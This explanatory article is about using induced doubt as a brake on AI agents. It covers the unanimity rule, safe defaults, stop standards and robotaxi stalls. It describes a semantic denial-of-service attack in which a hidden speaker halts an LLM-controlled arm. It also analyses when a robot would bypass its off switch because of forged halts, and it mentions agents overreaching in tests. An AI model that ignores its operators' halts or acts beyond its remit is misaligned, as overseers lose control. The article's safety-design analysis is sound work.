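# Halting an AI agent by making it doubt: safety brake and denial-of-service risk

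## How doubt can stop an agent

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions, such as moving a robot arm or booking a flight. A designer can make an agent cautious by having it consider every description of the world it has not ruled out (its plausible models) and act only if acting is the better choice under all of them. One credible reason for doubt is then enough to stop it. The agent's operators, the people or bodies with the right to stop it, can use such doubt as a brake, but an attacker can also use it to keep the agent from doing its job.

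Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, describe a hypothetical warehouse where a robot arm sorts packages. A large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to read and write, controls the arm using camera images, task instructions and a transcript of what the arm's microphone picks up. When a worker shouts a warning, the model halts the arm, as it should. Then somebody hides a five-dollar Bluetooth speaker behind a shelf and plays a sentence about the motor overheating. The model receives the sentence through the same transcript and halts the arm again, which stops the sorting. Steinberg and Gal did halt language models in simulated robots with short warnings of this kind.

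The two warnings look alike in the transcript, and the camera can't show which is true because it can't detect heat inside a motor. If the arm ignored every voice, the speaker couldn't stop it, but it would also ignore the worker's warning. The worker is a bystander, someone who has no special authority over the machine but may still have a true warning to give. An induced halt occurs when someone stops the arm by deliberately giving it grounds for doubt, whether for good or bad reasons.

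### The unanimity rule

Economists had a rule for acting only on agreement long before language models existed. *Knightian Decision Theory* (Bewley, 1986), which a journal published in 2002, proposed a theory of choice for people who do not know the odds. The standard theory assumes that a person can rank any two options or finds them equally good, which economists call completeness. Together with the theory's other assumptions, completeness implies that the person chooses as if they had a single probability for each event.

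Bewley dropped completeness to formalize a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) calls an event risky if its probability is known and ambiguous otherwise. Someone betting on a fair die can rank any two bets, but someone deciding whether to back a new kind of business may have no grounds for choosing one probability over another, and so no grounds for ranking the venture against keeping the money. Completeness would still require a ranking, even though the evidence does not support one.

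A person who cannot rank two options still has to do something, so Bewley added an assumption of inertia, under which the person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. In the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), Bewley made the assumption precise in three ways and defended it as rational.

For an agent, the status quo is its default: what it does when it does not act on a new plan, such as standing still. Let C be the set of plausible models, d the default and a some other action. Write V(a, m) for the expected value of a if model m is correct. The agent leaves d for a only if

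V(a, m) > V(d, m) for every m in C.

Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020) state Bewley's criterion in this form in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, with each member of C representing a different theory of how the world might turn out. Some economists replace "greater than" with "at least as great as", as *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) does. The strict version is safer for a brake because a tie then leaves the agent where it is. The name "unanimity rule" comes from picturing the models as a panel of experts who "should all agree" (*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, 2020).

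A bet from Hill (2016), *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, illustrates the rule. An urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportions, and nine of fifteen draws so far have been black. The bet pays $15 if the next ball is black and loses $10 if it is white. If p is the proportion of black balls, the bet's expected value is 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 0.4. A person who considers only proportions from 0.45 to 0.75 plausible takes the bet, because its expected value is positive for all of them. If the person also considers 0.35 plausible, they decline, because the expected value at that proportion is −$1.25.

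Hill objects that the rule ignores the stakes. Multiplying both sums by 100,000 doesn't change the rule's answer, because the bet's expected value doesn't change sign under any model. Yet a sensible person might take the small bet after seeing fifteen draws but want far more evidence before risking a million dollars. An agent that follows the unanimity rule also ignores the stakes, since a model that rates an action slightly worse than the default blocks it just as a model that predicts a disaster would.

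When the models disagree, the agent has no ranking of its options, so it stays with the default without having concluded that the default is better. Doubt stops a robot arm whose default is to stand still. If the designer had made continued sorting the default, the same disagreement would keep the arm sorting.

### Why an added model can only remove actions

Suppose an action scores +4, +2 and +1 relative to the default under three plausible models, and the agent acts. Someone then gives it reason to consider a fourth model, under which the action scores −1, and the agent stops. An agent that averaged the four scores with equal weights would get +1.5 and go ahead.

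| Ratings of the action, relative to the default | Lowest rating | Agent under the unanimity rule | Average | Averaging agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4, +2, +1 | +1 | acts | +2.3 | acts |
| +4, +2, +1, −1 | −1 | halts | +1.5 | acts |
| +4, +2, +1, −1, +10 | −1 | halts | +3.2 | acts |

An attacker adding one model at equal weight would need it to give a rating of −7 or lower to stop the averaging agent. If the fourth rating stays at −1, the averaging agent would stop only if it gave that model at least a 70% chance of being right. Under the unanimity rule, the −1 rating is enough to stop the agent, even when a fifth model gives a rating of +10 (last row of the table).

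This holds in general. Let A(C) be the set of actions the agent will take when its plausible models are C, and let C′ be a larger set that contains every model in C. By the rule, any action in A(C′) beats the default under every model in C′. That includes every model in C, so the action is also in A(C). Enlarging C can therefore remove permitted actions but never add any.

Anyone who can add a suitable model can halt the agent, and adding more models will not restart it. Someone has to remove the model that halted it, for instance with evidence that rules it out. In the warehouse, a thermometer reading showing that the motor is cool would rule it out. The language model in Steinberg and Gal's scenario has no such reading, which is partly why the warning about the motor works.

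The proof assumes that the default, the available actions and each model's ratings stay fixed. A new option that every model rates above the default, such as sorting at a quarter of the speed, could get the agent moving again without removing any model. To halt the agent completely, the added model has to rate the default at least as high as every other available action. A warning about the motor, for example, may rule out lifting boxes but not calling a technician.

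Other kinds of cautious agent lack the property. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares the unanimity rule with a worst-case rule, which weighs the action's lowest expected value across all models in C against the default's lowest. Suppose the agent has a single model, which values the action at 3 and standing still, the default, at 5. Under either rule it stands still. Now add a model that values the action at 2 and standing still at 0, perhaps because the building is on fire. The worst-case agent compares 2 with 0 and acts. The agent under the unanimity rule still stands still, because the first model values acting below standing still. New doubt can therefore make a worst-case agent act, so a designer who wants doubt only to stop an agent, never to start it, should not assume that every form of pessimism will ensure this.

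### How someone adds a model

One way to make an agent doubt is to give it evidence that conflicts with what it already has. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of whether agents know when to hold back, includes the example of an agent that must write a briefing from an approved policy file. The file's data lists the version as 2024, but the official registry lists it as 2025. Either record could be wrong, so the agent now has two plausible models of the situation instead of one, and the briefing is right under only one of them.

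A warning can also make an agent consider a possibility it had been leaving out. How strong the warning must be depends on how the agent decides which models to consult. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent that ranks its models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined share passes a fixed level, for example 95%. Suppose four models have shares of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%. The top three add up to 97%, so the agent leaves out the last. The agent then receives a warning that is twice as likely if the last model is true as it is under any of the others. Updating on the warning raises that model's share to about 6% and lowers the combined share of the other three to about 94%, so the agent now has to include all four. Cohen and Hutter's agent then applies a worst-case rule and can hand a decision to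 a mentor. If the agent used the unanimity rule instead, a model with a 6% share could halt it outright.

Under this method of choosing models, later evidence can also remove a model from the set, so an agent of this type is not permanently stuck. But it needs evidence against the warning. New arguments for the task will not help while the dissenting model remains in the set.

The doubt may concern the agent's instructions rather than the facts. For example, the agent may receive a message, apparently from the operator, saying that nobody approved the task. In Bewley's theory, the models differ only in their probabilities, and the chooser's values stay fixed, but a designer can extend the theory by including in each model an account of what the operator wants. The proof still holds because it depends only on how the action compares with the default under each model. OpenAI (2025) asks for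 something similar in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It wants the assistant to identify which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. An action that is right on one reading of an instruction and wrong on another is better than the default under some plausible models and worse under others.

There is a case for building agents that can doubt in this way. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a robot that learns what a person wants from that person's choices and can act, do nothing or defer. They prove that when the person sometimes chooses badly, the robot will remain under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. An agent that could not doubt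 its instructions would be hard to fool with a forged message, but would also have less reason to defer when a real operator objected.

### Availability, false halts and missed halts

In security engineering, availability means that a system does its job when needed. One definition in the *availability* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary is "being accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity". A denial-of-service attack targets availability by stopping a system from working without taking it over. NIST's *denial of service (DoS)* entry also covers delaying time-critical operations, where the critical time may be milliseconds or hours depending on the service. The hidden speaker fits the definition even though its owner didn't break into anything or gain control over where the arm moves. A speaker that made the arm pause for ten seconds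 every minute would also fit.

A false halt is a halt when there was no danger, and a missed halt is a failure to halt when there was. The speaker causes a false halt, as does an honest worker who mistakes steam for smoke. It follows from the proof that enlarging C, with everything else fixed, turns some actions into halts and never turns a halt into an action. Enlarging C can therefore only make missed halts rarer and false halts more common. If a designer responds to every accident by adding another model to consult, the agent will end up very safe but will seldom work.

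### How closely language-model agents follow the rule

Agents built on language models stop, refuse or ask when a text looks like a warning, but they don't do this by checking an action against an explicit set of models. The best evidence on what they do instead comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four language models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an added option to decline. The less confident a model was in its original answer, the more likely it was to decline. In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers altered the internal activity that tracks confidence. The model declined less often when they raised it and more often when they lowered it.

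Kumaran and colleagues describe the process as a comparison of confidence with a threshold. This is closer to the averaging agent than to the unanimity rule, since one dissenting possibility matters only to the extent that it lowers confidence. The models in the study are now old and were answering trivia questions, so the result only suggests how an agent with tools might work.

In practice, such agents halt inconsistently. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks in which a single altered detail makes acting right in one task and wrong in the other. The details include a missing parameter, conflicting constraints and a risk that emerges partway through. An agent gets a pair right only if it acts in the first task and refuses or asks in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 of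 the models got fewer than half. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight, found no suitable replacement, and only then reported a problem. The unanimity rule doesn't protect against dangers the agent hasn't considered, so it would have prevented this only if, before cancelling, the agent had counted "no replacement exists" among its plausible models.

The pattern looks better in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

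The one-way property does not hold for these agents. A language model that halts after reading one sentence may start again after reading another, because nothing forces it to keep taking the first objection into account. In Steinberg and Gal's simulations, two different warnings halted the models more often than a single warning did, while repeating the same warning sometimes halted them less often. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as corroborating evidence. If so, the models add up evidence, whereas under the unanimity rule one objection is enough to halt an agent.

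A developer could build the veto into the system. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes an algorithm that draws an answer from one of several models, then decides whether to release it based on the models that give it the lowest probability. At the strictest setting, one model can block an answer by giving it zero probability. If no answer passes within a set number of rounds, the system returns nothing.

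Developers can also get part of the one-way effect through the guidance they give a model. In its constitution for Claude, a document that describes how the model should behave, Anthropic tells Claude to be wary of unverified text that claims an operator's authority, but less wary if the text asks for more caution. For example, if the operator has allowed swearing and a doubtful message in the operator's name forbids it, Claude can stop swearing. This is sensible when a forged message would only make the reply more polite. A forged message that tells an agent to stop work does more harm, yet the agent will still resist it less than a forged permission. The constitution also lists checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks as a fault of overcautious models.

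## Choosing what the agent does once it is halted

A halted agent falls back on its default, so a halt is only as safe as that default. If the warehouse arm stops while holding a box, its motor has to keep drawing power to hold the box up, which makes things worse if the warning about overheating was true. A driverless car that stops in the fast lane of an expressway may be in more danger than it was while driving. The unanimity rule requires a new plan to beat the default in every plausible model, but it doesn't test whether the default is safe, so the designer has to test that beforehand for each situation in which the agent might halt.

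### Fail-safe, fail-passive and fail-operational design

A fail-safe system moves to a harmless state when something goes wrong. The classic example is a train's air brake. Air pressure in a pipe running the length of the train keeps the brakes released, and a drop in pressure applies them. If the pipe bursts or a coupling breaks, the train stops without anyone having to notice the fault. The EU's Machinery Regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2026) has a similar rule for remote-controlled machines, which must stop automatically if the driver loses control, a safety-related part develops a fault, or no validation signal arrives within a set time.

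This works for trains because a stopped train is usually safe. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so many autopilots are fail-passive, meaning that after a fault they drop out without disturbing the aircraft and leave the flying to the pilot. Like an agent under the unanimity rule, such an autopilot acts only while its sensors agree. When they disagree, it disconnects, sounds an alarm and hands control to the pilot.

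That person has to be ready. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. The crew stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential function after a fault. Airliners that land automatically in thick fog need to be fail-operational, because a pilot who can't see the runway can't reliably take over in the last seconds. They carry enough independent equipment that if one part fails close to the ground, the rest can complete the landing.

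To keep an agent working through doubt, a designer needs a second way to do the essential part of the job that doesn't depend on whatever is in doubt. For a car, this could be a simple controller that steers to the roadside using only the car's own sensors and accepts no text. Spare equipment protects against broken parts but does little against doubt, because three copies of a language model reading the same transcript could all halt at the same sentence.

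### Stopping a machine safely

Machine builders distinguish several ways of stopping. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three:

| Stop category | What happens | Effect on an arm holding a box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | The arm coasts or sags unless it has a mechanical brake, and a gripper that needs power drops the box |
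| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | The arm stops in a controlled way, and mechanical brakes then have to hold it |
| 2 | The machine brakes under power, and the power stays on | The arm holds its position and can resume quickly, but the motors keep working |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 0 depends on the fewest working parts, so it is the right choice when the motor's control electronics may be at fault. But it is not always the quickest way to stop a machine, because a saw blade keeps spinning after the power is off. The Machinery Regulation therefore requires an automatic brake on woodworking machines wherever someone could touch the tool while it runs down.

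Category 2 seems to suit most doubts, since they pass and the arm can soon resume work. But if a warning about an overheating motor is true, category 2 is the worst of the three. A designer who expects such warnings could have the arm lower the box first and then make a category 1 stop.

The regulation also covers machines that move around by themselves. A remote supervisor may only start or stop such a machine, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. Being able to move it matters because a machine can stop in a hazardous place. The machine must keep carrying out its own safety functions while the supervisor is giving orders, so a remote command to move doesn't switch off obstacle detection.

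EU law on artificial intelligence sets a similar standard in more general terms. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's provision on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". Article 14 doesn't define a safe state, but on any sensible reading, a button that stops a system by cutting its power fails this requirement if the power cut drops a load on someone.

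The provision does not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products that Annex I covers. An amending law in July 2026 postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively. The same law treats machines separately, requiring the Commission to add the Act's high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation through further legislation by 2 August 2028, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duty would therefore apply to the warehouse arm through machinery law.

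### Standing still while the world moves

Standing still is safest when nothing else is moving, and robots in crowds were an early example of when it is not. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) considered a robot that predicts where each pedestrian will walk and looks for a path that avoids them all. The further ahead it predicts, the larger the area where each person might be. In a dense crowd these areas soon cover every way forward, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem. An agent under the unanimity rule would freeze for the same reason, because for every path, a pedestrian would step into it in at least one plausible model.

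More precise predictions of each person don't solve the problem, because a dense enough crowd leaves no gap for the robot even when it knows exactly where everyone would walk in its absence. People get through crowds because they make room for one another, so Trautman and Krause had the robot predict everyone's movements jointly, including how pedestrians would adjust to the robot. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2015), Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in 488 runs with a real robot. Their best version did about as well as a human operating the robot remotely, at densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that didn't expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

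Another option is for the agent to commit only to the first part of its plan. In *Contingency Planning Over Probabilistic Obstacle Predictions*, Hardy and Campbell (2013) had a driverless car plan several paths at once, one for each way the surrounding traffic might behave. The paths share the same first stretch, so the car can start driving before it knows which one it will need.

Both remedies would also help an agent under the unanimity rule. Joint prediction removes the models in which people keep walking as if the robot weren't there. That lets the robot move, but the prediction is wrong for a pedestrian who is looking at a phone. Contingency planning keeps the same models and adds a smaller action. Moving half a metre forward, with room left to stop, can be better than standing still under every plausible model, even when crossing the whole hall isn't.

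Waiting can also leave an agent unable to take a better action later. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that some of Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the Fourth of July in 2026. A car with an empty battery can no longer pull over. For software the danger may be different, since halting a security scanner or monitor can leave the system it guards unprotected.

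SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state a car should reach to lower the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not continue its trip. A level 3 system may rely on a person who is ready to take over, but a level 4 system has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

The definition requires a stop but barely specifies where. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith has spent four years trying to have a minimum standard added. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it waits for remote help by pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. On this view, a car that can only stop and wait still depends on a person, even if that person is working remotely.

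### What a halt costs

A small model shows how quickly the choice of default starts to matter. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a car halts in a traffic lane for T minutes. Each minute costs c = $2 in delay. There is also a chance that another vehicle runs into it, which would cost D = $50,000. If collisions happen at a constant rate of λ = 0.001 per minute, the probability of one during the halt is 1 − e^(−λT), and the expected cost of the halt is

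cT + (1 − e^(−λT))D.

The car could instead pull over first. Suppose the manoeuvre carries a 1 in 500 chance of the same $50,000 collision, a one-off expected cost of $100, and that a parked car is ten times less likely to be hit. The cost is then

$100 + cT + (1 − e^(−λT/10))D.

| Length of halt | Freeze in the lane | Pull over first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $52 | $107 |
| 10 minutes | $518 | $170 |
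| 60 minutes | $3,032 | $519 |

Pulling over becomes cheaper than freezing once the halt lasts more than about 2.2 minutes. Almost all the cost of freezing comes from the risk of a collision. Delay accounts for only $20 of the $518 cost of a 10-minute freeze.

When the car halts, the length of the wait is unknown. Suppose nine halts in ten end after half a minute and the tenth lasts an hour. Always freezing costs $327 per halt on average. Always pulling over at once costs $145, even though most of the manoeuvres turn out to be unnecessary. The cheapest of the three policies, at about $78, is to wait just over half a minute and pull over only if the doubt hasn't cleared. So a designer can have the agent freeze briefly and then move to something safer when a timer runs out, instead of picking a single default.

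The model's weakest assumption is that the rate λ is constant. λ would be far higher on a fast road at night than on a quiet street, and it may rise during the halt as traffic builds up. The model also leaves out harm to other people, such as delaying an ambulance stuck behind the car. Including such harm would further strengthen the case for pulling over. It also affects how much doubt should halt the car, which is a separate decision.

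### Four possible defaults

| Default | Works well when | Goes wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Nothing nearby is moving and the agent isn't partway through anything | The surroundings change, or the agent is holding a load |
| Finish the current safe step | Stopping halfway would do more harm than finishing | The doubt is about that very step |
| Move to a safer state | A safer place is close and the way there is clear | The way there is blocked or also in doubt |
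| Hand over to a person | The decision needs judgement and someone is free to make it | Nobody answers in time |

Finishing the current step matters for software as much as for machines. An agent that halts for doubt after cancelling a customer's flight but before rebooking leaves the customer without a seat, much as some agents in Liu and colleagues' tests did. Database transactions solve a version of this problem by grouping several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. An agent could reserve the new seat before giving up the old one, so that a halt at any point leaves the customer with at least one booking. Where it can't order the steps like that, the designer should decide in advance which steps it may finish after a halt, because an agent that chose for itself could treat almost anything as part of the current step.

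The unanimity rule can also prevent the agent from moving to a safer state. If the agent treats pulling over like any other plan, one plausible model in which the roadside is under water will block it, and the car will stay in the lane. Making pulling over the default avoids this, because the agent needs no agreement to carry out its default, but the car will then sometimes pull over where it shouldn't. A reasonable compromise is a short list of fallbacks in a fixed order, with a simple sensor check before each: the roadside if the cameras show it clear, then the next side street, then a stop in the lane with hazard lights on.

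During a storm on 18 November 2026, a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped in front of water spouting from the street and blocked one of the few lanes still passable, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). Not driving into the water was sensible, but the car waited in a bad place.

The default action should also do little harm when repeated, since anyone who can halt the agent can trigger it again and again. Lowering a box twenty times a day is a nuisance, but if the default were to shut down a production line that takes an hour to restart, a few false warnings could stop work for a whole shift.

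### Handing the decision to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter developed a mathematical model of one way to hand over control. Their worst-case agent can let a mentor choose an action for it. The mentor can be a person or an existing program that the designers trust.

At each step, the agent randomly picks one model of the world and one of the mentor's behaviour, favouring more probable models, and calculates how well the mentor would do if both were right. It then takes its own worst-case value, which is the best result it can guarantee across all the models it consults, and adds a positive random amount. The agent defers if the mentor's value is higher than this total. Because of the random amount, a small advantage for the mentor leads the agent to defer only some of the time.

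Suppose the agent can guarantee itself 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mentor would get 0.7. If the random amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers when that amount is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. If the agent can guarantee itself nothing, it always defers. A warning could cause this by making the agent consult a model in which every course of action earns zero from then on.

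Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's probability of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero over time, while its performance comes to match or exceed the mentor's. As evidence accumulates, the models the agent uses come to predict the results of its actions accurately. Its worst-case value then catches up with what the mentor could achieve, so it has little to gain by asking.

They also proved that an agent that is pessimistic enough will probably avoid causing any disaster that has never happened before. Among the agent's models is one that matches the real world exactly, except that all reward ends for good once the disaster occurs. Until then, no evidence can distinguish this model from the truth, so the agent will probably keep consulting it. This one dissenting model gives any plan that causes the disaster a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks another plan or,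 if every plan scores zero, asks the mentor.

The guarantee covers only the agent's own actions. The theorem still holds if the mentor causes a disaster, so safety depends on the mentor being trustworthy. The proofs also assume that the true description of the world is among the agent's models, and computing what the agent should do is infeasible unless those models are very simple. The most important assumption for someone designing a brake, and an easy one to miss, is that the mentor always answers immediately, and the agent has no rule for what to do while it waits.

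### When many agents ask at once

Waymo's cars have such a rule, which is to wait for the answer after asking a remote worker for confirmation. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a worker to confirm that it is safe to go. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In its first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog in some cases delayed answers and added to the congestion.

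Waymo (2026) gave fuller figures in a January filing with California's utilities regulator. It counted 829 cars that operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections until someone replied. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

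Over the eleven hours, the cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest, at most 63. The total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, which overstates how often doubt halted a car, but it leaves out stops of less than two minutes. The filing doesn't give the lengths of the stops, so it's unclear how long the cars blocked a lane before driving on.

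The effect on emergency services is also hard to determine. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative told the regulator stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". At a city hearing in March, a supervisor showed video and described fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars (Wang, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, 2026). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) adds in its account of the hearing that the surge in requests that had left cars waiting also delayed answers on the hotline for first responders.

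Handing over to a person works when agents become doubtful at different times, but a power cut makes them all doubtful at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fleet has 800 cars and ten remote workers, who can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour between them. If each car asks once every four hours, 200 requests an hour come in and hardly any car waits. If a blackout makes each moving car ask every half hour, requests come in faster than the workers can answer them. The queue grows until 500 cars are waiting and the 300 still driving send only 600 requests an hour. Each request then takes about 50 minutes to get an answer, though a worker still spends only a minute on it.

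Under the earlier cost model, a 50-minute freeze in a traffic lane costs about $2,540 and a 50-minute wait at the roadside costs about $450. Doubling the staff would cut the queue to 200 cars and the wait to ten minutes, but most of the extra workers would be idle on an ordinary day.

When many cars have the same question, answering it once for all of them takes less work than answering each car separately. Waymo says it can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives every car there the context it needs and reduces the number of requests. An internal alert also goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so staff can step in earlier. The risk of giving the whole fleet one answer is that a mistake affects every car at once.

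Smith points to other ways remote help can fail. A power cut could take down the wireless network, so no answer would arrive however many people were on duty. A car might also reject the remote worker's suggestion. In San Francisco some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard for a system that handles each request separately. These failures matter less if a car that gets no answer can find a safe place to stop by itself.

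A larger simultaneous stop followed in China on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 robotaxis of Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless taxi service, stopped in the roads of Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some stood in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, and none pulled over, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops. There were minor collisions and some passengers were stranded on an expressway, but police said nobody was injured. The cause seems to have been a fault rather than doubt about the road, and nothing in these accounts points to a deliberate attack, but a car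 stopped in the middle lane is equally exposed whatever the cause.

Operators can avoid some of these halts by suspending service early. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during the November storm, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Five days later, it announced a pause before the next storm arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Cars kept in the depot can't block flooded streets, but riders lose the service.

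## Checking that induced doubt would stop the agent

A safe default helps only if the agent returns to it when its operators raise a doubt. An agent that plans ahead may have reasons to override the doubt, to settle it without the operators, or to avoid hearing about it. Researchers have studied these reasons with a simple game about an off switch.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever a certain person wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot has a plan, and it can carry it out at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or defer. Deferring means proposing the plan and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

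Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Deferring beats acting by 4 because the person stops the plan whenever it would do harm. The same reasoning works for any plan. If U is the plan's value to the person, acting yields the average of U and deferring yields the average of max(U, 0). Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or switching off. When the robot thinks the plan could help or harm the person, deferring is strictly better, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

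A confident robot has little reason to defer. If the plan is good with probability 0.99, acting yields 9.8 and deferring to a person yields 9.9, so the robot gains only 0.1 by deferring. A warning that lowers its confidence to 0.6 raises the gain to 4. In this game, induced doubt stops the robot only indirectly, by making it more valuable to defer to a person, who can then stop it. The larger gain matters when deferring also lowers the payoff. If a delay subtracts 1, for example, the confident robot would act and the doubtful one would still defer. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if deferring lowers the payoff at all, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a person who never makes mistakes.

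The argument also needs a person whose decisions depend on whether the plan is good. If the switch went off at random, the agent would never do better by deferring than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to have the car show the toddler a big red off switch.

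Most operators fall somewhere between the toddler and the perfect judge. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly when a robot defers to a person who makes mistakes, but makes fewer of them when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it defers when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β,

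where β measures how error-prone the person is. With β = 1 and an expected value of 2, the robot defers only if σ is at least 2. With a person twice as error-prone, σ would have to be at least 2.8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot becomes less useful if its designer tries to secure the brake by making it doubt everything. In their simulations, the robot achieved most when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but produce less value, and value fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

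The robot in this game averages over its uncertainty, but an agent under the unanimity rule would treat the same plan differently. Suppose the agent has two plausible models, one in which the plan is worth +10 and one in which it is worth −10, and its default is to stand still. It won't act, because acting is worse than standing still under the second model. It won't ask either, because under that model the person would refuse, so asking and standing still are both worth 0, and the strict rule keeps the default when there is a tie. The designer can avoid this by making asking the default. Asking should then carry a small penalty, since otherwise acting could never be strictly better than asking and the agent would ask about everything.

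### When attackers forge halts

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't consider an attacker who imitates the person, so this section extends their game by adding one. Suppose the attacker blocks a good plan with probability q. Blocking bad plans changes nothing, because the person would have stopped them anyway. For the 60/40 plan, deferring is now worth 6(1 − q), which is less than the 2 from acting at once when q exceeds 2/3.

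A robot that is more confident in its plan has a much lower threshold for rejecting the brake. If the plan is good with probability p, and a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, the threshold is (1 − p)/p.

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring without attacks | Share of good plans an attacker must block before acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 67% |
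| 75% | 5 | 7.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 11% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Even if the attacker only wants to stop the sorting in a warehouse, frequent forged halts give the robot a reason to bypass the real operator, because it can't tell forged halts from real ones. The robot acts on its own estimate of q, so an agent that never learns about past attacks would not change its behaviour. It could still learn to bypass the operator if its developer later trained it on records in which most halts turned out to be mistakes.

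The extension assumes that a blocked plan is lost for good. If the robot can carry it out later for half its value, deferring is worth 6 − 3q. Even if the attacker blocks every good plan (q = 1), deferring is worth 3, which is still more than acting. Making halts easy to recover from therefore protects the robot's incentive to defer as well as the value of its plans.

### Agents that would rather not listen

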